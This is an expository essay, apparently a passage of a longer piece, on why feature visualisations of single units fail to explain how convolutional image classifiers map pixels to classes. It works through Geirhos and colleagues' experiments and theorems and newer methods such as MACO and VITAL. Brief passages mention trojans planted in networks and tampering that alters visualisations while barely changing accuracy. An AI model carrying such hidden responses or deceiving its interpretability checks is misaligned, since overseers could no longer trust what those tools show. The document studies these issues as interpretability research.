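# Why pictures of single neurons do not explain how a convolutional network gets from pixels to classes

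## What a unit is, and the two questions a picture of it should answer

An image classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as Siberian husky or sports car. A convolutional neural network is a classifier that passes the image through a stack of layers, each made up of many small computations called units. Training, rather than a programmer, determines what each unit computes. The training procedure repeatedly runs the network on labelled photographs, each time slightly adjusting its weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) so that the scores move closer to the labels. The finished network classifies well, but training doesn't provide an explanation of how it does so.

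Researchers have tried for more than fifteen years to get such an explanation by making pictures of units. In the best-known technique, feature visualisation, a computer synthesises an image that makes one hidden unit's activation, the number it outputs, as high as possible. For some units the result looks like a dog's head or a wheel, but a recognisable picture is not enough to establish what the unit does. To help explain how the network gets from pixels to classes, a picture of a unit should answer two questions. The first, on the input side, is what in an ordinary photograph makes the activation high or low. The second, on the output side, is how a high or low activation affects the class scores.

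### From pixels to class scores

The input to the network is a block of numbers. The two networks that matter most here both take images of 224 × 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers in all. Both networks' designers first subtract the average over the training images, so zero means average rather than black.

A convolutional layer turns one such block into another. One unit in the first layer has a filter, a grid of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. The network lays the filter over a 7 × 7 patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight at the same place, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. Then it moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until it has covered the image. This process, called convolution, produces a 112 × 112 grid of numbers called a channel. The first layer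 has 64 channels, one for each filter.

The sum then passes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without a step like this between them, the layers would be equivalent to a single set of pixel weights per class. This would remove most of the difficulty of explaining the network, but also most of its capabilities.

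Later layers repeat the operation on channels instead of colours. Leaving aside how far the filter jumps at each move, the activation of unit u at position p is

a_u(p) = ReLU( b_u + Σ_k Σ_q w_u(q, k) · a_k(p + q) )

where k runs over the channels of the layer before, q over the places in the filter, w_u holds the weights and b_u is the bias. A positive weight means that activity in channel k raises unit u, and a negative weight means that it lowers it.

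A unit is one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer (a layer in which each unit has a separate weight for every number in the previous layer). A channel has one activation at each position, and researchers often average these activations into a single number. Many authors loosely call a whole channel a "neuron".

The receptive field of an activation at one position is the part of the image that can affect it. In the first layer it is 7 × 7 pixels. It grows in later layers because filters combine neighbouring positions and because pooling layers shrink the grid by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. In InceptionV1, one of the two networks, the receptive field is 19 pixels wide after the next large convolution and up to 59 pixels wide one stage later. High in the network, a single activation can depend on almost the whole photograph.

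At the top, both networks average each remaining channel over its positions and feed the averages to a last fully connected layer, which outputs one score, or logit, per class. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers, so the probability of one class depends on the scores of all the others.

The list of classes comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The 2012 version has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*). Some classes are very similar. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) shows a Siberian husky beside an Eskimo dog, which are separate classes that most people would struggle to tell apart.

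Szegedy and colleagues' paper also introduced InceptionV1, which they called GoogLeNet and entered in the 2014 ImageNet competition. The network has 22 layers with weights. It starts with a few ordinary convolutions, followed by nine inception modules. Each module runs four branches side by side on the same input: a 1 × 1 convolution, a 3 × 3, a 5 × 5, and a pooling step. A 1 × 1 convolution combines channels at a single position. The network also uses 1 × 1 convolutions inside the branches to reduce the number of channels before the larger filters, which need more computation. The module then stacks the outputs of its branches. In the module that interpretability researchers call mixed4a, for example, the branches output 192 + 208 + 48 + 64 = 512 channels. The nine modules, mixed3a to mixed5b, output 5,488 channels in total. A label such as 4e:55 means unit 55 of mixed4e. The layers up to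 and including mixed3b contain 1,056 units, few enough for *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* to sort them all into groups.

ResNet-50, from He and colleagues, starts with the same kind of 7 × 7 layer, followed by sixteen blocks of three convolutions each (1 × 1, 3 × 3, 1 × 1). Its distinctive feature is a shortcut that adds each block's input x to the function F(x) the block computes, just before the final ReLU. The block's output is therefore ReLU(F(x) + x), and the block only has to learn what to change in x. The blocks fall into four stages, whose outputs have 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels on grids that shrink from 56 × 56 to 7 × 7. The network averages each of the last 2,048 channels over its grid and computes the 1,000 class scores from those averages.

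### How researchers make a picture of a unit

Feature visualisation is a search for the image x that makes

a_u(x) − λ R(x)

as large as possible. Here a_u(x) is the unit's activation, averaged over positions if the unit is a channel, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The weights of the network stay fixed throughout. Training changes the weights to suit the images, and this procedure changes an image to suit the weights.

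The search method, called gradient ascent, starts from an image of random noise. The computer runs the image through the network to get the unit's activation, then calculates how much a tiny increase in each pixel would raise or lower that activation. These derivatives make up the gradient, and a standard algorithm called backpropagation computes all of them in one pass from the unit back to the pixels. The computer adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image, x ← x + η ∂a_u/∂x, and repeats the process. This finds a local maximum, an image for which no small change increases the activation, and a different starting image may lead to a different result.

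This simple version fails on a network trained on photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) show in *Feature Visualization* that it produces an image full of fine, meaningless noise to which the unit still responds strongly. They do not fully understand the cause, but pooling layers and filters that skip positions seem to contribute, since both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Nearly every advance in the method since its invention has been a way to suppress this noise.

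One remedy is jitter, in which the program randomly shifts the image by a few pixels before each step, and may also rotate or rescale it slightly. In effect, the program maximises the unit's average activation over many slightly altered copies of the image. This favours patterns such as a curve or an eye, which still excite the unit after small changes, over noise that excites it only when every pixel is exactly in place.

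Fourier parameterisation treats the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that make large areas lighter or darker to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The program adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of adjusting pixels. Broad waves dominate natural images, so the program scales the strengths to give every frequency equal energy. The search then changes broad shapes easily and adds fine noise slowly. The program does something similar for colour, because red, green and blue values rise and fall together in photographs. These changes alter the route the search takes but leave the maxima where they were. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether they only speed up the search or also affect which maximum it reaches.

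At each of 2,560 steps, the program in that article pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, scales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by at most 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding off. It has no explicit penalty R(x), because the random transformations and the wave representation serve the same purpose. The look of a feature visualisation therefore depends on both the unit and the choices of whoever wrote the recipe.

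Replacing a_u with a class score gives a picture of a class instead of a hidden unit. The score works better than the probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) reports poor results with the probability and explains that the easiest way to raise it is often to lower the other classes' scores. *Feature Visualization* also reports better images from the score but treats the reason as less certain. The softmax may simply be harder to optimise through.

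The idea goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They called it activation maximisation, a term still used in the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019). They trained small, non-convolutional networks on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels across. Instead of using a penalty, they kept the overall size of the image fixed by rescaling it after every step. They tried nine random starts for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it excited mainly its own unit. They hoped that the pattern might be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". With patches 20 pixels across, however, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they suspected that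 the method had worked so well before because the images were so simple.

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet class scores, with the sum of squared pixel values as the penalty. Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) instead started with real photographs and projected a unit's activation back to the pixels that had caused it. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that this procedure matches the gradient everywhere except at the ReLUs. Researchers went on to look for ways to reduce the noise. According to *Feature Visualization*, in 2015 they introduced penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels, blurring, and jitter, and in 2016 a filter that smooths the image but preserves its edges. Yosinski and colleagues' *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several penalties and produced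 visibly clearer images.

The most lifelike pictures came from Nguyen and colleagues' *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* in 2016. They searched only among images that a second network, trained to generate photographs, could produce. The results look almost real, but this makes them harder to use as explanations, because a viewer can't tell which parts come from the unit and which from the generator. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert returned to weaker constraints. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, still use much the same method, with random transformations and images built from waves instead of pixels. They apply it to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network without convolutional layers.

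Dataset examples, which often appear alongside these pictures, are the natural images in a dataset that activate a unit most. They need no optimisation, but the viewer has to guess what they have in common. In an example from the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, a channel's top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, so the channel may respond to the dog, the ball, or both. Synthesis was meant to settle such cases, but how reliably it does so is disputed.

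A saliency map colours each pixel of one image by how sensitive a unit or a class score is to it. Simonyan and colleagues measure the sensitivity of a class score y_c to a pixel value x_i by the size of the derivative ∂y_c/∂x_i, and take the largest value across the three colour channels. A large value means that a tiny change to the pixel would change the score a lot. This is a narrower claim than "the network used this pixel", and the maps also have faults.

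### Reading the weights at the two ends

We hardly need any of this for units at the edges of the network. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of pixels and passes it through a ReLU, so its 147 weights form a 7 × 7 colour image. Where the weight for red is large, red raises the activation. Feature visualisation adds nothing here, as Erhan and colleagues noted. Among all patches with a given norm, the one that maximises a weighted sum is proportional to the weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers print first-layer weights all the time but almost never print any others.

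At the opposite end it is the output side that one can read. In both networks a class score is a bias plus a weighted sum of the averaged channels of the last convolutional stage:

y_c = b_c + Σ_u w_cu · ā_u

where ā_u is the average activation of unit u. Each of these units has 1,000 weights, one per class. If ā_u rises by 1 the score of class c changes by exactly w_cu, in every photograph, whatever the other units are doing. One can sort the weights and write down which classes the unit speaks for and against. What in the photograph makes ā_u rise is another matter, since the whole of the rest of the network lies in between.

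The reverse is true of first-layer units, whose inputs are easy to read but whose effect on the classes is obscure. A unit in a middle layer has neither advantage, because its weights connect it to units on both sides that also need explaining. Fleuret's course notes, *Looking at parameters*, show this difficulty already in the second layer of LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The 32 first-layer filters are recognisable edges at various angles. Each second-layer filter is a row of 32 5 × 5 grids, one for every channel below, and it is hard to see anything in them. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says that the first layer's weights have built-in context, because everyone knows what a red pixel is, but that for other layers one has to understand the units first.

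An obvious thought is to multiply the layers together and get pixel weights for the middle unit after all. Take a unit that computes v · ReLU(Wx), where the rows of the matrix W hold the pixel weights of the layer below and v holds the unit's weights on that layer. Its gradient with respect to the image is

vᵀ D(x) W

where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every lower unit that is active on image x and a 0 for every one that is not. (Erhan and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for an older, smoother activation function.) If D never changed, vᵀDW would be a fixed set of pixel weights, as readable as a first-layer filter. But D depends on the image. Another photograph switches other units on, and the middle unit then has other pixel weights.

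One can leave D out, as Voss and colleagues quite often do, and they call the result expanded weights. Sometimes this gives a clear picture and sometimes it is badly misleading. Unit 345 of mixed3b, which responds to the boundaries of objects, depends heavily on the fine-texture detectors two layers down, with a sign that changes from case to case. Its expanded weights make this dependence look very small. The unit gets its input from units that detect a change from fine texture to smooth surface, some in one direction and some in the opposite one. In each of those units, fine texture raises the activation on one side of the boundary and lowers it on the other, so the positive and negative contributions cancel when they are added up across both directions.

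### Two factors, and a network of three pixels

The chain rule of calculus states exactly what is missing. Let a_u stand for the activations in one complete layer, complete in the sense that every path from the pixels to the scores runs through it. The stacked output of an inception module qualifies, and a single branch of it does not. In ResNet-50 the output of a block qualifies but the layers inside the block do not, because the shortcut goes round them. For such a layer,

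∂y_c/∂x_i = Σ_u (∂y_c/∂a_u) · (∂a_u/∂x_i)

The left-hand side is how much a small change in pixel i moves the score of class c. Each term on the right belongs to one unit and is the product of how much the pixel moves the unit and how much the unit moves the score. These factors are the input side and the output side again, for small changes. In a convolutional layer the sum runs over every position of every channel, which comes to 1,024 × 14 × 14 = 200,704 terms after the third stage of ResNet-50. Both factors depend on the photograph, because different photographs switch different ReLUs on.

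A unit's most activating image supplies neither factor for an ordinary photograph. The first factor, ∂a_u/∂x_i, is the slope of the activation at the photograph, but the synthetic image is a different point, usually far from the photograph. With an explicit penalty, all we know about the slope at the synthetic image is that it exactly balances the slope of the penalty there, since otherwise the search would have continued. The second factor, ∂y_c/∂a_u, is an even clearer case because the optimisation doesn't use the layers above the unit. Replacing every weight in those layers with random numbers would ruin the classifier, but the same procedure from the same starting noise would return the same picture.

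The picture is still useful. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the program put everything in the image there because it raised the activation, so the picture establishes a causal link, whereas a collection of dataset examples shows only a correlation. That seems right, apart from whatever the recipe contributes. But the picture establishes the link for only one input, and how far it extends to ordinary photographs needs to be tested. On the output side, if the picture shows a wheel and the network has learned to recognise cars, the unit probably raises the scores of cars, but this is a guess about layers that played no part in making the picture.

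An example small enough to work by hand shows how such a bet can fail. Take an image of three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), two hidden units and two classes, A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

h₂ = x₃

A = ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂)

B = ReLU(2h₂ − h₁)

The ReLUs on A and B stand in for the layers between a middle unit and the class scores in a real network. Without them, h₁'s effect on each class would be the same in every image, as it is for a unit in the last hidden layer.

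Feature visualisation of h₁ gives (1, 1, 0). The first two pixels go to their maximum, and the third has no influence on h₁, so even a slight penalty on brightness sets it to 0. Because the picture shows two bright pixels and class A has a positive weight on h₁, a reader would naturally conclude that h₁ detects a bright pair and that a bright pair is evidence for A.

The next comparison uses three images that all contain the bright pair and differ only in the third pixel. Removing h₁ means setting it to zero and computing the scores again.

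| Image (x₁, x₂, x₃) | h₁ | h₂ | A | B | A without h₁ | B without h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1, ¼) | 1 | ¼ | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |

For the image (1, 1, 0), the natural reading is correct. Removing h₁ lowers A from 1 to 0, so A's score depends entirely on this unit. For the image (1, 1, 1), h₁ has the same picture and the same activation, but removing it leaves A at 0 and raises B from 1 to 2, so its only effect is to lower B. Someone who knew only the picture and the exact activation could not tell these two cases apart.

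The chain rule leads to the same conclusion. In the image (1, 1, 0), ∂A/∂h₁ and ∂h₁/∂x₁ are both 1, and x₁ has no effect on h₂, so ∂A/∂x₁ = 1 × 1 + (−2) × 0 = 1. In the image (1, 1, 1), ∂h₁/∂x₁ is still 1, but ∂A/∂h₁ is 0 and ∂B/∂h₁ is −1. Slightly darkening the first pixel therefore lowers A in the first image and raises B in the second.

A picture of a unit also doesn't show which other inputs activate it. Another unit could be g = (x₁ + x₂)/2. Like h₁, it has (1, 1, 0) as its most activating image and 1 as its highest activation. Yet on the image (1, 0, 0), with only one bright pixel, g outputs ½ and h₁ outputs 0. Their pictures are identical, even though h₁ activates only when both pixels are bright and g activates when either one is.

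For the image (1, 1, ¼), even a unit's effect on the output depends on how one measures it. Removing h₁, which has an activation of 1, lowers A by ½, to zero, where the ReLU stops it. It also raises B from 0 to ½, which changes the decision from A to B. The derivatives ∂A/∂h₁ = 1 and ∂B/∂h₁ = 0 don't predict these changes, because they measure the effect of a very small change in the unit. Removal takes h₁ all the way from 1 to 0, past the point at ½ where A reaches zero and B starts to rise.

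## What the most activating image of a unit leaves out

Units h₁ and g in the three-pixel example have the same most activating image but respond differently to (1, 0, 0). Their weights are hand-picked, though, and the method might work better on a trained classifier. Such a network might process a feature visualisation much as it processes a photograph, or a careful reader might be able to infer the rest of a unit's behaviour from its picture. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested the first possibility on InceptionV1 and proved theorems about how much any reader could infer.

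### A class's picture and its photographs, layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues studied output units, which give the class scores, because nobody disputes what these units respond to. The "airplane" unit, for example, was trained to respond to airplanes. The researchers synthesised images that maximise a class score, fed them back into the unmodified network, and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same class. Nearly all photographs of airplanes contain wings, so a unit that responds to wings should be active for most of them. If the synthesised image explains how the network gets from photographs to the airplane score, it should activate mostly the same units as the photographs do.

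To compare two images in one layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation. This replaces each activation by its rank among all the activations that the same image causes in that layer, then correlates the two sets of ranks. If there are n activations, no ties, and d is the difference between an activation's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 if both images put the activations in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose four units have activations 9, 4, 2 and 1 on one photograph and 50, 8, 3 and 5 on another. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 3. The squared differences between ranks sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because ρ depends only on the order, it doesn't matter that 50 is so much larger than 9. This is useful because feature visualisations usually produce much larger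 activations than photographs do. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation led to the same findings.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, since any two photographs have something in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore calculated two reference values for each layer: s_same, the typical similarity between photographs of one class, and s_diff, the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. They then rescaled s_vis, the similarity between photographs of a class and its feature visualisations:

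scaled similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means that cat photographs resemble the cat picture as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that they resemble it no more than they resemble photographs of airplanes.

The researchers counted 138 layers and sub-layers in InceptionV1, the largest of which holds 802,816 values. Comparing every pair of validation photographs would have taken about 1,800 years, so they drew ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, dropped photographs that the network misclassified, and compared a fixed fraction of the remaining pairs.

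The scaled similarity stays near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rises in the last third. In most layers, then, a cat photograph has about as much in common with the synthetic cat as with a photograph of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

The picture's activations inevitably become somewhat more similar to the photographs' towards the end of the network, because the search made the class score high and the last layers lead directly to that score. The network may still process the picture and the photographs differently in earlier layers, since quite different activations in one layer can produce similar ones in the next, as when two different sets of inputs add up to the same weighted sum.

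### How much weight the comparison can bear

An anonymous reviewer asked whether the pictures fail only because they are unlike anything in the training data. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the reference values with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard models are roughly 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects from outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object produced more similar activations than an ImageNet photograph and its class's picture did, which would not be expected if unfamiliarity alone scrambled the activations.

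This leaves two possibilities. Either unfamiliarity plays no part, or the pictures are much further from ordinary photographs than NINCO is. The second seems quite likely to me on the paper's own evidence

A small network that Geirhos and colleagues trained to tell feature visualisations from photographs was right 99.49% of the time. If feature visualisations are too strange to activate the units that photographs usually activate, that would explain why they fail to show how the network processes photographs, but it would also make them poor evidence about those units.

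Geirhos and colleagues accept that early layers may respond differently to synthetic and natural images, because a synthetic cat can have odd colours and textures and still be a good picture of the features the network uses to recognise cats. They expect the responses to agree in later layers, where *Feature Visualization* describes units for parts of objects, but the similarity stays low well into the middle of the network.

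The similarity measure may account for part of the gap, however. The correlation runs over every value in a layer, so it compares activations position by position. Class visualisations tend to repeat a motif across the frame, whereas a photograph usually shows one animal against a background. A channel that responds to ears would be active in a dozen places for the visualisation and in two for the photograph, and the correlation counts this as a difference even though the same channel is responding. Two photographs of cats also differ in where the ears are, so the upper reference value allows for some differences in position, but not for the repetition. Averaging each channel over its positions before ranking would separate which channels respond from where they respond.

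The comparison also does not distinguish active units from units that matter to the class score. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives an example from ResNet-50. In an image that excites a unit for ears, one unit in a preceding block was highly active on the ears and another on the background, but only the activity on the ears was relevant to the ear unit. A visualisation that left out the background would be less similar under the Geirhos measure, even though it would be just as good an explanation.

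The experiment also covers only ten output units of one network and uses only one method to make the pictures. A hidden unit in a middle layer has fewer layers below it, and its picture may match the photographs that activate it better or worse than an output unit's picture does. Geirhos and colleagues expect that the results might differ for other networks.

A picture made to show what a unit responds to can activate the same units as real photographs and still be misleading. For example, if every cow in the training set stands on grass, a unit might respond only to the grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would activate the same units as the photographs, but it would wrongly suggest that this unit responds to cows.

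### What a maximum and a minimum determine

The theorems start from a generous assumption. Gradient ascent finds only a local maximum, but here the reader gets the true maximum and the true minimum. Let f(x) be a unit's activation on image x, with pixel values and activations both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reader receives

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

that is, the least and most activating images and the activations they cause. The task is to predict f(x) for a new image, by any rule at all. Geirhos and colleagues consider three versions of it: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it to within a small error, and predicting only whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

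A reader who always guesses the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2, needs neither image and is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that, without strong knowledge of the function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any f and any rule, there is a function with exactly the same Φ, possibly f itself, for which the rule's prediction is off by at least half the range on some image.

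What the reader knows about f in advance makes surprisingly little difference:

| Known in advance about f | Can Φ guarantee the value, exactly or approximately? | Can it guarantee which extreme is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat pieces, like any ReLU network) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (brightening pixels never lowers it, or never raises it) | No | No |
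| It is convex (never above the straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex functions the unavoidable error shrinks from half the range to a quarter. The limit on slope reduces the error only when it is less than twice the slope needed to climb steadily from the minimum to the maximum, because the function must then climb over most of its domain.

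The proof needs only two functions that agree on Φ and disagree somewhere else. Unit h₁ can supply one of them:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

r = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Both h₁ and r are 0 at (0, 0), their minimum, and 1 at (1, 1), their maximum. At (1, 0), h₁ is 0 and r is 1, because h₁ needs both pixels to be bright and r needs only one. A reader who has only Φ must predict the same number v for both functions at (1, 0). The errors are |v| and |1 − v|, which add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least ½. The reader has the same problem with the easier question, since h₁ is at its minimum there and r is at its maximum.

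Geirhos and colleagues use the same idea in the general case. One function stays at its minimum until halfway between x_min and x_max and then rises, while the other rises immediately and reaches its maximum at the halfway point. Along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, h₁ and r do this. Because of the flat stretches, r also reaches its maximum at points other than (1, 1), which the theorem allows. Tilting the flat stretches very slightly would make the maximum unique and keep almost all of the disagreement.

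Even two weighted sums can defeat the reader:

p = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

q = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

On the unit square, p and q both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 1), this time with no ties. At (1, 0), p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. So p depends almost entirely on the first pixel and q on the second, but their pictures are identical.

*Don't trust your eyes* uses a mirror-image case in its proof, with the minimum at (0, 1) and the maximum at (1, 0). It also claims that a minimum at (0, 0) always allows exact recovery of the function, but p and q are counterexamples. A minimum there gives the constant term, but a maximum at (1, 1) then gives only the sum of the two weights. The theorem still holds, because correcting this error adds cases in which recovery fails.

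The affine result depends on confining the pixels to a box. If the search instead kept the image's norm at 1, the most activating images would be proportional to the weights, at about (0.99, 0.11) for p and (0.11, 0.99) for q, and a reader could easily tell them apart. Geirhos and colleagues mention this exception. First-layer filters are readable for the same reason, but the exception doesn't extend to units in higher layers.

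### From no guarantee to failure in practice

The theorem shows that another function can have the same picture as a unit and behave differently, but not that training on ImageNet ever produces such a function. The pictures may therefore still be reliable in some networks. The paper also proves a version for trained networks, but the proof relies on training data chosen so that such a function fits best. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for ordinary training to learn, which seems fair, but they leave open how often this happens.

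The theorem also measures error on the worst image, which may be one that no camera would take. According to the paper, similar results hold for average errors, with constants that depend on the number of inputs. InceptionV1 has so many inputs that the average version might be much weaker. People do predict some units' responses from pictures better than chance. This is consistent with the theorem, because their guesses may happen to suit the units that training produces. However, the theorem gives no way to know in advance when they will.

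Even several pictures of a unit don't guarantee that we know how it responds to similar images. Two piecewise affine functions can share five or ten local maxima and still differ greatly near each of them. The same is true of collections of dataset examples.

If a synthetic image activates a unit far more strongly than any photograph can, nearly every photograph may produce an activation closer to the unit's minimum than to that peak, and the image does little to explain why the unit responds more to some photographs than to others. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) measured such a gap in a model that predicts brain activity, not in an image classifier. Their synthetic image for the brain's face area produced a predicted response of 0.343, compared with 0.080 for a portrait photograph.

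Geirhos and colleagues tested one prediction of their theory on real units. If simpler functions are easier to read from a picture, units that behave more like weighted sums should be easier for people to interpret. They took 84 units of InceptionV1 with interpretability scores from earlier human experiments, started feature visualisation from each unit's 20 most activating photographs, and measured how much the gradient changed direction from one step to the next. For a weighted sum, it would not change at all. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start of the search tended to have better scores (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.001). But a broader measure, how far the whole search path departed from a straight line, was not correlated with the scores (ρ = 0.02, p = 0.86). They regard the evidence as preliminary, which is right given the second result.

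Deliberate tampering provides stronger evidence. Researchers altered the visualisations of all of InceptionV1's output units, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.15% to 68.74%.

Geirhos and colleagues still see a use for the pictures. Their summary for the ICML conference describes feature visualisation as "best used for exploration / hypothesis generation". A picture of a wheel suggests that a unit may respond to wheels, which still has to be tested on photographs. They also recommend showing dataset examples alongside the pictures, and ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the layer-by-layer comparison on it.

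### Pictures that stay closer to photographs

An obvious response is to make the synthetic image more natural. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, proposed a method known as MACO. An image built from waves has a magnitude for each wave, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues found that class visualisations for a vision transformer put far more energy into fine waves than photographs do. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over natural images and searches only over the phases φ:

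x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)), where r is the average of |F(x′)| over natural images x′

Here F is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, and F⁻¹ rebuilds the image from them. The constraint is fairly weak. An image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks something like cloudy noise, so most of what makes a photograph look like a photograph still depends on the search.

In the intermediate layers of ResNetV2, a later version of ResNet, MACO's class pictures were closer to photographs of the same class than the older method's were (a distance of 1,248 against 1,837). Of the results in the paper's main text, this is the closest to the path comparison, but it doesn't show how similarity changes from layer to layer. MACO's score was hardly better (313 against 318) on the FID, another standard measure of realism, which compares whole collections of images.

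Fel and colleagues also found a trade-off between how natural a picture looks and how strongly it activates its target. When they removed the random crops and the added noise from MACO's procedure for another transformer, the pictures' class score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the pictures became less like real photographs. They acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that it may take an unnatural image to show that a network relies on something spurious.

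According to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), Tagade and Rumbelow's Prototype Generation places only weak constraints on the image and is meant to produce images that "follow more natural internal activation paths". The quotation describes the method's aim, not a measured result. The report also says that Tagade and Rumbelow stopped maximising the class score when the task was to find trojans, which are hidden responses that someone has planted in a network. They did so because the strong natural features of the class tended to hide the subtler planted ones.

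VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, also replaces maximisation, in this case with a search for a synthetic image whose activations in each channel have the same distribution as those of real reference images. The references are random photographs of the class for an output unit, or the most activating patches for a hidden one. The program sorts each channel's activations across positions, in both the synthetic image and the references. It then adjusts the synthetic image's pixels so that the largest activation approaches the references' largest, the second largest approaches their second largest, and so on. Sorting discards position, so an ear may appear anywhere, but the image can't fill up with ears unless the photographs do. For hidden units, the program also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, to keep out incidental backgrounds.

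VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognise than MACO's. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, correctly classified 66.6% of VITAL's pictures and 12.9% of MACO's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' own test, in which six other networks correctly classified 82–97% of its ResNetV2 pictures. The two tests used different networks and image sizes, so the scores evidently depend a great deal on the method and setting.

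VITAL's main text doesn't report the path comparison. The method makes activations in about five chosen layers resemble those of photographs, so agreement in those layers would partly result from the method itself. Agreement in the layers between them would be more informative. VITAL may also add something to the image only because the reference photographs contain it, which brings back the problem of the dog and the tennis ball, except where the relevance weights separate the two.

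Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the single best image with a whole distribution of images. Let p₀(x) be the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) the activation to be explained. They sample from

q(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(β s(x))

where β sets how strongly the activation counts. Of all the distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another.

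For the two weighted sums, this method recovers information that the maximum loses. Suppose every point in the unit square is equally likely and β is 10. For p, the sampled images have an average first pixel of 0.89 and an average second pixel of 0.58. For q, the averages are reversed. In principle, the complete distribution q(x) determines the function up to a constant, since log(q(x)/p₀(x)) equals β s(x) minus a constant. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a reader who has only the two extremes. In practice, a reader sees only a handful of samples, and they come from a diffusion model, a generator trained on images, used in place of p₀. It is therefore hard, once again, to separate the unit's contribution from the generator's. Zhou and colleagues test the method on learned features of DINOv3, a vision model trained without class labels, so it remains an open question whether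 such samples would follow the paths of photographs through InceptionV1.

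## Whether people and programs can predict a unit's activation from its explanation

The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues allows two units to have identical pictures and respond differently to a photograph. How much this matters for trained units is a question for experiments in which people study a unit's pictures and then predict its response to new images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the benefit of an explanation in such an experiment as

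utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term matters because people often guess right without any explanation.

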